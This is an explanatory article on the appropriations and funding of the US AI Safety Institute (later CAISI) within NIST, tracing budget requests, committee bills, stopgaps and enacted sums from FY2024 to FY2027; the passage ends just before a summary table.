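# Appropriations and funding of the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI

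## How federal money reaches the institute

The US government tests advanced AI models through a small institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. The institute works by agreement rather than regulation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mission includes signing voluntary agreements with AI developers, running unclassified evaluations of the risks their models may pose in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. It also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it examined in 2026. The rest of its output is guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026),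 for example, invites public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

No act of Congress created the institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI, to support the duties the order had assigned to the department. On June 3, 2025, under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). NIST (2025) said that month that the center would stay within the agency. An executive order of September 29, 2026 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" (SI),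 and by November NIST was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Money without a founding law

Congress usually sets up and funds a federal program through two kinds of law. An authorization creates a body or program and may cap its funding, but it provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. For example, the spending act for fiscal year (FY) 2026, whose text is in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), provides $385.9 million for construction "as authorized by sections 13 through 15" of the NIST Act, an older law that permits the building work. The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends.

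The institute has received appropriations without an authorization of its own. The money goes to NIST, which has a founding statute, and Congress provides most of it as one sum for the agency's "necessary expenses". An agency's leaders can generally set up an office and fund it from such a sum if the work falls within the agency's existing legal duties. House rules let members object to spending that no law has authorized, but the House can waive that rule, which applies only to its own debates and does not bind the agency that later spends the money.

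The arrangement is quick to set up but fragile. One commerce secretary created the institute by announcement, and nineteen months later another changed its name and mission, also by announcement.

### From request to contract

NIST's money comes from the annual Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, one of 12 regular spending bills, which also funds the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The FY2026 act provided $82.6 billion, of which NIST received $1.85 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

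The institute's funding begins as part of NIST's budget request. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two of the agency's directors, NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which fits it to the secretary's priorities and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget. In June 2026, NIST was carrying out its FY2026 budget, Congress was working on the FY2027 budget, and NIST was already preparing its request for FY2028, which would not begin until October 2027. The institute's testing plans therefore go into a budget before developers have built many of the models it will test.

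The president then sends Congress the budget, which is a proposal and provides no money, but the institute is easy to find in it. The FY2027 request would raise CAISI's funding by $17 million, from $11 million (NIST's figure for the existing level) to $28 million. The budget presentation also listed the work the increase would pay for, including tests for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, and analysis of leading Chinese models.

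Next, the House and Senate appropriations committees each write a CJS bill, amend it in a session called a markup and publish an accompanying report. For FY2026, the Senate committee finished this step on July 17, 2025. The bill contains the large sums, and the committee uses the report to explain them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Report Language* (2021), a typical report has an account-by-account analysis, tables that compare the bill with last year's funding and the president's request, and directives to agencies, some about single programs. By custom, instructions about an office as small as the institute go in the report.

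The two chambers must then agree on one text. For FY2026, their leaders negotiated a package of three spending bills, which the House took up on January 8, 2026 and President Trump signed on January 23. The package came with an explanatory statement, which appropriators use to divide the act's large sums among programs and to give agencies directions. Section 4 of the act gives this statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as one from a formal House–Senate conference.

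The act funds the institute through a single paragraph for Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), the account that also covers NIST's laboratories. The paragraph does not name the institute or set an amount for AI testing. It provides $1,249,239,000 with only a few conditions. NIST must pass $405,331,366 to a list of outside projects, may move up to $9 million into a fund for shared services, and may spend no more than $5,000 on official receptions.

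Congress can name specific NIST programs in the law. The next paragraph of the act gives $175 million to the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps smaller manufacturers, and $37 million to Manufacturing USA.

The institute's funding is specified only in the explanatory statement that accompanies the year's final spending legislation. According to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks spending bills, the statement sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand the agency's AI efforts through CAISI. Report language alone generally does not legally bind an agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts*.

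After the president signs the act, NIST draws up a detailed spending plan that divides the account among its programs. The FY2026 plan went through a review in the executive branch, which gives the administration another chance to influence how much the institute gets. OMB also releases an agency's money in portions over the year. The institute can obligate its money only after these steps. Obligating money means making a legal commitment to pay it, for instance by signing a contract for computing time or employing an evaluator. The act makes STRS money available "until expended", so if the institute has not committed some of it by September 30, NIST can still use it the following year.

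### Reading the figures

The size of the STRS account is a poor guide to what NIST can spend on its own work. The reason is directed spending, money that Congress assigns to named outside projects, and which passes through NIST's budget without paying for NIST's research. Gates and Szakal separated the two:

| STRS account, $ million | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
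|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Directed spending | 0.0 | 405.3 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 1,000.0 |

Between FY2025 and FY2026, the money for NIST's laboratory programs, the source of the institute's share, fell by about $13 million, even though the account as a whole grew by $392 million. NIST cannot make up the difference from the outside projects, because the act forbids it to transfer their money to any other purpose. The institute's $10 million was about 1.2% of the laboratory money in FY2026.

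The FY2026 statement directs NIST to spend no less than $55 million on AI research and up to $10 million on CAISI. "No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST would fall short if it spent $50 million on AI research. "Up to" sets only a maximum, so NIST could spend $6 million on CAISI and still comply. NIST could therefore follow both instructions while giving the institute very little, provided that it spent enough on AI elsewhere in its laboratories.

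NIST can also move some money after the act has passed. A reprogramming shifts money between programs within one account, for example from quantum research to AI testing, both of which STRS covers. A transfer moves money between accounts and must be authorized by law. Under section 505 of the CJS act, NIST must first take a proposed reprogramming to the appropriations committees. In principle, the institute could therefore grow mid-year without a new law, but another NIST program would lose the money, and the committees could object.

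### When a year starts without a bill

Congress is supposed to finish its spending bills by October 1, but it often does not. If nothing replaces a missing bill, the agencies it funds get no new money and must stop most of their work, which is called a government shutdown. To prevent or end a shutdown, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies, usually at the previous year's rate. The institute has been through several such delays.

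FY2026 began with no enacted CJS bill and a 43-day shutdown. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) recounts that Congress ended the shutdown with a continuing resolution that ran to January 30, 2026. The full-year act came a week before that deadline, nearly a third of the way through the fiscal year. A manager at the institute who wanted to hire in October could not have known the year's budget until late January.

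Congress did not pass a regular CJS bill for FY2025. Instead, on March 15, 2025, President Trump signed a full-year continuing resolution that held most accounts in the bill at their FY2024 level. NIST's STRS account fell by $223 million, or 20.6%, from $1.08 billion. The cut matched the directed spending that Congress had put into the account the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). It therefore fell on outside projects, and NIST's own programs kept their funding. There was no new explanatory statement for NIST, so Congress gave no new direction about the institute that year.

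FY2027 has also begun on a stopgap, which runs to December 11. The House cleared it unusually early, on September 1, 2026 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). At the end of November, another extension looked more likely than finished bills. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, who expected a continuing resolution into February or March, perhaps with some "anomalies". Anomalies let a particular program spend at a different rate. The White House had already asked Congress for several, including ones for missile defense and wildfire suppression.

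A continuing resolution holds funding at last year's rate, which is mainly a nuisance for an office with a flat budget but a bigger problem for one that is due to expand. The increase to $28 million has to wait for a full-year act unless Congress writes in an exception or NIST finds money elsewhere in its laboratories. Whether that act includes the increase depends on what the two committees have agreed.

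## What presidents have asked for

Three presidential budgets have covered the institute. President Biden sent Congress the first, for FY2025, in March 2024, and President Trump sent the next two. Only the third gives a separate figure for the institute.

| Request, $ million | NIST total | STRS account | Money for the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 (Biden) | 1,498.5 | 975.0 | An unstated share of a $47.7 million increase for AI |
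| FY2026 (Trump) | 831.9 | 707.2 | No sum given |
| FY2027 (Trump) | 853.9 | 729.2 | An increase of about $16 million, to $27 million or $28 million |

None of the three included outside projects in the STRS account, so the STRS column shows what each president requested for NIST's own work.

### FY2025: a shared increase for AI

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) requested a $47.7 million increase for all of the agency's AI work, from $35.0 million to $82.7 million. NIST planned to spend the increase on the AI Safety Institute, then four months old, and on a separate program of AI research, standards and testing. The $47.7 million is often cited as Biden's request for the institute alone, but it covers both, and the submission does not show how the money would be divided.

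Larger numbers also circulated. The White House budget set aside $65 million for AI across the whole Commerce Department, part of it to establish the institute. *FY 25 Budget Requests Released*, from the trade newsletter WTTL, and *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, both reported $50 million for the institute. This is probably the $47.7 million rounded up and credited entirely to the institute. Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025) correctly described the money as additional funding for AI research, standards and testing.

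NIST justified the increase by citing its duties under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It wanted methods for measuring a system's safety, security and bias. The institute would write guidelines and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, run its own evaluations, and sponsor competitions in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and watermarking (marking AI-made content so that people can identify it). The second program would start building infrastructure for testing advanced models and help organizations apply NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risk.

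NIST proposed to measure success by counting the benchmarks it had evaluated on new testbeds. It expected three in 2025 and 12 in 2029 with the increase, and none in any year without it.

Of the $47.7 million requested, $27.5 million would have gone outside the agency as grants and research contracts, and $5.7 million would have covered pay and benefits for 44 new posts. Ten of those posts were for social scientists, which fits the emphasis on bias and AI's effects on society.

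Biden's request would also have increased funding for NIST, which houses the institute. Excluding outside projects, NIST's STRS account would have grown 9.5%, from $890.5 million to $975.0 million. About $26 million of the increase was for inflation, and nearly all the rest was for AI and quantum research.

However, NIST had calculated that growth from a stopgap funding level, and the final FY2024 act gave its own research programs only $857.2 million. NIST director Laurie Locascio told a hearing in May 2024 that the year's cuts had forced the agency to freeze hiring and lose students and postdoctoral researchers. According to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024), Locascio said NIST was on track to meet the executive order's deadlines, but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more funding for the institute. The full-year continuing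 resolution for FY2025 did not address the request.

### FY2026: a cut with no figure for the institute

The Trump administration published its FY2026 budget in two stages, beginning with an outline on May 2, 2025. In the covering letter, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (2025), wrote that a line-by-line review had found existing spending "contrary to the needs of ordinary working Americans". The outline proposed cutting NIST's funding by $325 million, or 28%, according to University of Oregon's *White House releases FY2026 “skinny budget” with significant cuts to science*. The stated reason, quoted by MeriTalk, was that NIST had funded awards "for the development of curricula that advance a radical climate agenda". Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) noted that the outline did not appear to address the AI Safety Institute.

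NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) then put the decrease at $628 million. The two figures describe the same proposal, but NIST measured from FY2024, when its budget included $303 million for outside projects that was already gone by FY2025. The remaining $325 million would come from ending the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership ($175 million) and cutting the STRS account ($150 million).

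The proposed $150 million cut was 17.5% of what the account had provided for NIST's own work. The laboratories would lose $125.5 million, the office for standards coordination and special programs $20.7 million, and central services $3.8 million. NIST planned to eliminate 579 of the account's 2,793 posts, about one in five, though some were already vacant.

Climate education accounts for little of the $325 million in cuts. More than half was support for small manufacturers, and most of the rest was general laboratory science. NIST proposed to end its greenhouse gas measurements program and to reduce or end work on environmental measurement, but its list of cuts also included firearm forensics, atomic spectroscopy, nanomaterials and computational chemistry. NIST gave a different justification, saying the cuts would let it meet its legal duties cheaply and invest in priorities such as AI and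 quantum science.

AI was thus one of the reasons for cutting other research, yet NIST requested no increase for any program. NIST called AI a priority in its request's chapters on the laboratories but did not mention the institute there by either its old or new name. A year earlier, NIST had placed its proposed AI increase in a portfolio for communications, networks and data systems. It now planned to shrink or end several programs in that portfolio, including health IT standards, and did not say how much the institute would get. The institute might have kept its funding under this budget, but only if NIST's leaders had protected it within a smaller account. A House subcommittee rejected the cuts to NIST.

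### FY2027: more for CAISI, less for NIST

The April 2026 request was the first with a figure for the institute, but the White House gave it no prominence. The Commerce chapter of the White House's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* lists investments in trade enforcement, export controls and ships for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but not in CAISI. NIST appears only under cuts, with a reduction of $993 million. The White House again cited a "radical climate agenda", this time with university grants from NIST's Circular Economy Program as an example, and called the manufacturing partnership underperforming.

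Two thirds of that reduction, $663 million, was one-time money that Congress had directed to outside projects. Without it, the proposed cut to NIST comes to $330 million, close to the $325 million cut proposed the year before, which Congress had just turned down. Unlike the earlier request, this one included an addition for CAISI.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts that addition at $16.053 million, which would bring the existing base of $11 million to a total of $27 million. Two months later, Gates and Szakal gave the figures as $17 million and $28 million. The likely explanation is in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the background paper for a July hearing. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, but $0.947 million of that is an adjustment to the base, mainly for higher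 costs. Gates and Szakal appear to have counted this adjustment as part of CAISI's increase. Based on the submission's figures, $27 million is the more exact total.

The base is also a little uncertain. NIST counted $11 million for CAISI and $56 million for AI as a whole, each $1 million more than in the FY2026 explanatory statement. House members who wrote to the appropriations committees in April 2026 used the statement's $10 million for CAISI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). An extra $1 million for CAISI from NIST's general laboratory money would explain both differences.

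### What the new money would buy

NIST divided the increase into two parts. About $11 million would pay for rapid testing of US and foreign AI systems to assess their performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. About $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, the most capable systems available, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The work would cover AI progress in the United States and elsewhere, as well as the cyber, chemical and biological threats and the Chinese models listed in the budget presentation.

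NIST's reasons for requesting more money had changed since 2024. It now cited "rapidly expanding demands on CAISI," President Trump's AI Action Plan, and American dominance over foreign competitors. It no longer cited bias and watermarking, but it still cited testing models for dangerous capabilities, as a matter of national security.

The staffing plan reflects the shift. Ten of the 34 new posts are for AI research or evaluation scientists, and two are for "senior cyber offense" specialists. None are for social scientists, and no job title mentions biology or chemistry, although two posts are for physical scientists. NIST assumed the jobs would take time to fill, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees in the first year.

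The increase is a third the size of the one Biden sought for all of NIST's AI work, but more of it would stay inside the agency:

| Share of the proposed increase | FY2025 request | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 12% | 32% |
| Grants and research contracts | 58% | 24% |
| Everything else, such as equipment and services | 30% | 45% |

With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight rapid testing and evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027, compared with four without it. From 2029 it expected to publish 12 with the increase and five without it. If the administration holds back finished evaluations, however, a larger budget will produce more testing but not more public reports. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two senior White House officials to let CAISI resume publishing its findings, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd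 (2026).

The increase may also overstate how fast spending on AI would grow. NIST had unspent AI money from earlier years and planned to commit $70.0 million to AI in FY2026, more than the $56.0 million Congress had provided for that year. For FY2027 it planned to commit $73.0 million, 4% more. NIST gives these amounts only for its AI work as a whole, so CAISI could grow quickly while other AI projects used up their reserves and shrank.

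### The cost to the rest of NIST

The FY2027 request would cut STRS money for NIST's laboratory programs by 13.6%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Those totals include CAISI, which would grow from $11.0 million to $28.0 million according to the presentation. Without CAISI, funding for the other programs would fall by $131.7 million, or 15.8%, from $832.9 million to $701.2 million. Using the submission's figure of $27 million for CAISI, the cut to the other programs would be 15.7%.

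NIST's list of program changes contains $145.1 million in laboratory reductions and a $16.1 million increase for CAISI, measured from a base that allows for inflation. The reductions are about nine times the increase.

An administration's budget can clearly favor the institute while shrinking the rest of NIST. Whether this works in practice depends on how much the institute needs from other parts of NIST and whether those parts lose money. The FY2027 submission allows a partial check because NIST replaced the account's three broad divisions with programs organized by subject.

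| NIST program, $ million | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, including CAISI | 56.0 | 73.0 | +30% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88.0 | 85.0 | −3% |
| Next-generation communications | 47.2 | 43.1 | −9% |
| Quantum science | 90.0 | 62.0 | −31% |
| Biotechnology and biomanufacturing | 57.4 | 38.0 | −34% |
| Fundamental and applied measurement science | 253.1 | 204.5 | −19% |
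| Measurement services, such as calibration | 78.9 | 80.2 | +2% |
| Manufacturing, fire, neutron and exploratory research | 173.3 | 143.3 | −17% |

The request would largely spare two of the programs most closely related to the institute's work. The cybersecurity program, the obvious source of help in testing whether a model can break into computer systems, would lose $3 million but keep all 199 of its posts. NIST's AI work outside CAISI, which includes benchmarks and standards, would stay at roughly $45 million. The administration could therefore expand the institute's cyber evaluations and study of Chinese models without doing much damage to the most closely related expertise.

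NIST wants CAISI to test for biological threats, but the program with NIST's biological expertise takes the deepest percentage cut in the table. That program's experience includes work on a harmless yeast, released by NIST in 2023, that emergency workers can use in place of anthrax when they practice detecting a biological attack. None of CAISI's new posts has "biologist" in its title, so CAISI would probably have to get this expertise from elsewhere in NIST, another agency or a contractor.

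The 34% cut may matter less to CAISI than its size suggests. The program would keep its 150 posts, so the people CAISI might consult would still be there. The savings would come from contracts, grants, supplies and equipment, which could leave those people with less equipment and outside help for any experiments CAISI needed. Part of the cut reverses a recent increase, as the request is 8% below the $41.1 million the program had in FY2025. Much of the program's work also serves drug manufacturers, who would feel the loss sooner than an AI evaluator would.

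The effect on services CAISI shares with the rest of NIST is harder to trace. NIST's central IT office runs the network and maintains the financial systems. The FY2026 request would have cut the budget line for central services by 22%, and NIST planned to save part of the money by spending less on network upgrades. NIST had said those upgrades would help it move large volumes of research data and shift more services to the cloud, both of which matter to an office that tests large AI models. The FY2027 request has no separate line for central services, so it is unclear whether their funding would shrink again. It would reduce funding for maintaining NIST's buildings, which CAISI's staff share with the laboratories.

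## What Congress has provided

Congress set a figure of "up to $10 million" for the institute in both FY2024 and FY2026. It set none for FY2025 and has not finished the spending bills for FY2027. Over those years, NIST's total budget fell from about $1.46 billion to $1.16 billion, then rose to $1.85 billion. Nearly all of that change was in money for outside projects, which NIST could not have spent on testing AI.

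### FY2024: the first $10 million

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute a month into FY2024, after the House and Senate had drafted that year's bills. NIST was running on a stopgap law and had no appropriation for the new office, so it paid the institute's costs from its general laboratory money until March 2024. Stopgap laws normally bar agencies from starting activities that had no funding the year before. The rule probably caused little trouble, because NIST already had AI programs and could treat the institute as an extension of them.

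On January 5, 2024, four senators requested a separate $10 million to establish the institute. Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell wrote to Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, who led the subcommittee that drafts the Senate's CJS bill. The four argued that the institute would address the risks of AI and also help the United States keep its lead in the technology.

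The senators also said they understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and in evaluating what models can do, and to speed up its work on testing environments. NIST would also form a joint research center on evaluation methods and support the institute's consortium, a group of companies and organizations that work with NIST on AI testing. The detail suggests that NIST had at least discussed the plan with the senators' offices. The senators described the $10 million as initial funding and did not estimate what the institute would cost once it was running.

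Congress granted the amount in the FY2024 spending act, which President Biden signed on March 9, 2024. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, took credit for it in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. He called the money a "down payment" that would help carry out Biden's executive order on AI. The four signers welcomed "$10 million in initial funding", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

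The four senators had asked for $10 million, and Congress allowed NIST to spend up to that amount. Schumer's announcement included the words "up to", which the senators left out. To fund the institute in full, NIST had to find the $10 million within a shrinking budget, because the act left its own research programs about $33 million below the stopgap rate.

In July 2024, the institute received a second $10 million, from the Technology Modernization Fund rather than the CJS bill. This government-wide fund helps agencies improve their computer systems, and the federal chief information officer chaired its board at the time. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced the award together with $3.8 million for the Energy Department to rebuild a 15-year-old system for handling data in nuclear emergencies.

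The Energy Department's project was a typical use of such a fund, but the institute had no old system to replace. The General Services Administration (GSA) justified the award by the needs of other federal agencies, which had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them. GSA expected a central testing service to save the government billions of dollars, but gave no calculation for that estimate. The award's stated uses were broad enough to cover most of the institute's work, including testing models and their safeguards, building evaluation tools and doing technical research.

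The institute had up to $20 million available from the two sources in 2024, twice the figure usually given for its budget. However, the second $10 million was a single award from a fund that pays in increments as a project proceeds. The award did not raise the baseline that Congress and NIST would use for the next year's budget.

### FY2025: a year without a figure

The full-year continuing resolution for FY2025, Public Law 119-4, kept funding for NIST's laboratories at the previous year's $857.2 million. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), NIST's total funding fell by about $303 million, or 21%, because it lost funding for outside projects. The loss of such projects also explains the reductions elsewhere in the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, according to the same report.

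Congress made some exceptions in the resolution, raising funding for two Justice Department accounts and allowing more spending from the Crime Victims Fund. It made no exception for AI testing, and Biden's proposed $47.7 million increase for NIST's AI work lapsed.

The resolution set no amount for the institute, which left the decision to NIST and the administration. Funding probably stayed near $10 million, since the laboratories had the same total as the year before, the most recent guidance from Congress was still the FY2024 figure, and NIST later put CAISI's existing funding at $11 million. But NIST could have given the institute much less, and when the Commerce Department changed the institute's name and mission in June 2025, no figure from Congress protected its budget for that year.

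### FY2026: the same figure again

The Trump administration had asked for $831.9 million for NIST in FY2026. Both chambers' committees proposed much more.

The House subcommittee approved its version on July 15, 2025. It provided $1.28 billion for NIST, nearly $123 million more than in FY2025, as MeriTalk reported. The whole increase was in the STRS account, which would have grown from $857.2 million to $980 million, while construction stayed at about $88 million. The full committee approved the bill in September by 34 votes to 28, with a focus on AI and on the disclosure of software vulnerabilities (Friedman, 2025, *House appropriators advance fiscal 2026 Commerce Dept. budget bill*).

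The Senate Appropriations Committee had approved a larger sum on July 17. Its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill* gives NIST $1.605 billion, including $1 billion for research and an extra $40 million for repairs and upgrades to its own facilities. The vote was 19 to 10, according to Friedman (2025), in *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*.

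The final act gave NIST $1.847 billion, more than either committee had proposed. The STRS account received $1.249 billion, compared with $980 million in the House bill and about $1 billion in the Senate's. The total was probably higher because negotiators combined the two chambers' lists of outside projects. Each chamber chooses its own projects, and members who have announced money for a university or hospital at home are reluctant to give it up.

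The institute got no such increase. The explanatory statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* counts CAISI's $10 million as part of the $55 million minimum for NIST's AI work. If CAISI received the full $10 million, that would be 18% of the minimum, leaving at least $45 million for AI research elsewhere in the laboratories.

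The stated purpose was to "expand" NIST's AI efforts through CAISI, but the maximum was the same amount Congress had allowed for setting up the institute two years earlier. Funding for NIST's other AI work appears to have grown substantially. The agency counted $35.0 million as its existing AI budget in early 2024, compared with the new minimum of $55 million, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same programs.

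CAISI's allotment was small compared with some others in the statement. NIST could spend up to $22 million on forensic science, more than twice CAISI's maximum. Congress set no minimum for CAISI, but it required NIST to spend at least $52 million on climate and energy measurement, a field that the administration wanted to cut. That was more than five times CAISI's maximum.

The final package had much broader support than the committee votes had suggested. Negotiators released their agreement on January 5, 2026, and it passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to fedbudgetguy's online guide to spending bills, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. President Trump signed it on January 23 as Public Law 119-74.

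NIST still had to decide how to divide the money. The explanatory statement gave agencies 45 days, until March 9, to submit their spending plans to the appropriations committees. On March 27, Gates and Szakal listed NIST's plan as still under review in the executive branch. Almost half the fiscal year had passed by then, and CAISI's managers had no approved figure for the year.

### Why NIST's record total misleads

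NIST's $1,847.1 million for FY2026 was a record for its annual budget and 60% more than it had received the year before. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that Congress had greatly expanded the agency and had chosen to leave the institute out. In fact there was very little new money for any of NIST's own work. The figures that Gates and Szakal presented in June separate it from the outside projects:

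| $ million | FY2025 | FY2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | −13.3 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0.0 |
| NIST's own construction and repairs | 87.8 | 128.0 | +40.2 |
| **Total without directed spending** | **1,157.0** | **1,183.9** | **+26.9** |
| Outside research projects | 0.0 | 405.3 | +405.3 |
| Outside construction projects | 0.0 | 257.9 | +257.9 |
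| **Total** | **1,157.0** | **1,847.1** | **+690.1** |

Outside projects accounted for $663.2 million, or 96% of the increase. Without them, NIST's budget grew by 2.3%, and that growth came from funding for building repairs. The laboratory budget, which funds the institute, fell by 1.6% before adjusting for inflation.

NIST itself cannot spend even the full $1,183.9 million. That total includes $175 million for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, and the explanatory statement requires at least 85% of that, about $149 million, to go directly to the partnership's centers around the country.

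The Senate Appropriations Committee obscured the difference in its summary of the final act, which has the same title as its July summary. The committee said the bill rejected the administration's proposal to cut NIST's research by $150 million and instead invested $1.25 billion in research on subjects such as AI and quantum science. The claim about the cut is largely true, since the laboratories lost only $13.3 million. But the $1.25 billion includes $405.3 million for outside projects, almost a third of the account, which is not part of NIST's research budget.

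According to Federal Budget IQ, the money for these projects can go only to nonprofit organizations whose work is clearly connected to the agency's mission, and members of Congress must disclose who will receive it. Some of it may well support useful research, but it does not help the institute. It also gives NIST more work, because the agency must oversee the projects as carefully as it does its other outside partners. The FY2026 CJS bill contained a little over $1.7 billion of this funding, more than a third of which passed through NIST.

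*FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics, excludes directed spending unless it notes otherwise, as specialists often do when comparing years. By that measure, NIST had about $1,157 million in FY2024, the same in FY2025 and $1,184 million in FY2026. Its budget was nearly flat while the AI Safety Institute's maximum funding stayed at $10 million.

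### FY2027: two bills and a stopgap

FY2027 is the first year for which Congress has had a specific funding request for the institute. The request is for $27 million or $28 million, depending on how NIST counts it. Neither chamber has publicly committed to that amount in its bill or bill summary.

The House committee acted first, approving its CJS bill 32 to 28 on May 13, 2026. *H.R. 8845* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) provides exactly $1 billion for the STRS account, including $274.6 million for outside projects. As in earlier years, the paragraph that funds NIST's laboratories and CAISI does not mention CAISI by name. Any amount for it would be in the accompanying committee report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

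The bill would determine how much money NIST has for an expansion. After funding for outside projects is subtracted, the laboratories would receive $725.4 million. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* puts this at $119 million below FY2026 and $4 million below the president's request.

NIST's laboratories are an exception to the general pattern of the bill. McKenzie (2026), in *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*, reported that the cuts to science agencies were far smaller than the White House wanted. That was true of NIST as a whole, which would receive $1,025.2 million excluding outside projects, compared with the $854.0 million requested. But the committee reached that figure by keeping the Hollings partnership, which the president wanted to end, at $175 million. For the laboratories, it proposed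 a slightly larger cut than the president had.

The laboratory total leaves two main possibilities for CAISI. If NIST raised the center to $28 million, its other laboratory programs would share $697.4 million, 16% less than in FY2026. If CAISI stayed at $11 million, the cut to the others would be 14%. Expanding CAISI would therefore deepen the other programs' cut only slightly, but their managers would still have good reason to resist losing another $17 million.

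The House Appropriations Committee presented the bill as a way to counter China, partly by investing in AI and other emerging technologies, but within the Commerce Department the bill would put far more new money into export controls than into research at NIST. It would raise funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides whether companies may sell advanced chips abroad, from $235 million to $450 million, an increase more than 12 times the one requested for CAISI.

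The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) took six months longer, releasing its CJS text on November 12 along with four other spending bills. The fiscal year was already six weeks old, and the bill was still at an early stage, with its text labeled a draft in preparation for a markup.

Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the draft bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among the fields the money would support. It does not mention the institute, which by then had become CAISI. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with similarly general support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies.

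The Senate's $1.1 billion is hard to compare with the House figure because the summary does not separate outside projects from NIST's own work. If the total excludes outside projects, NIST would have roughly 7% less than in FY2026 but more than under the House bill. If it includes them, NIST could get less than the House proposed. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* found that the Senate would keep most civilian research accounts close to their FY2026 levels, which fits better with the first reading. Funding near that level would make it easier to expand CAISI without deep cuts to the other laboratories.

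NIST is running on a continuing resolution that expires on December 11. For example, an office with $10 million a year would get about $2 million for the 72 days from October 1 to that date, and one with $28 million would get about $5.5 million. CAISI is therefore getting about $3.5 million less than it requested for this period, unless NIST makes up the difference from other laboratory money. If the stopgap continued until the end of February, the gap would exceed $7 million. A full-year act could still provide the whole increase, but CAISI would have only seven months left to hire people and sign contracts with it.

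In June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill that would write the institute into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would not solve this problem, because an authorization provides no money.

### Requests, committee bills and final sums

The table shows the amounts for the institute and for NIST at each stage. It omits the FY2024 drafts, which the House and Senate wrote before the institute existed, and their FY2025 bills, which lapsed. Figures in parentheses exclude outside projects.

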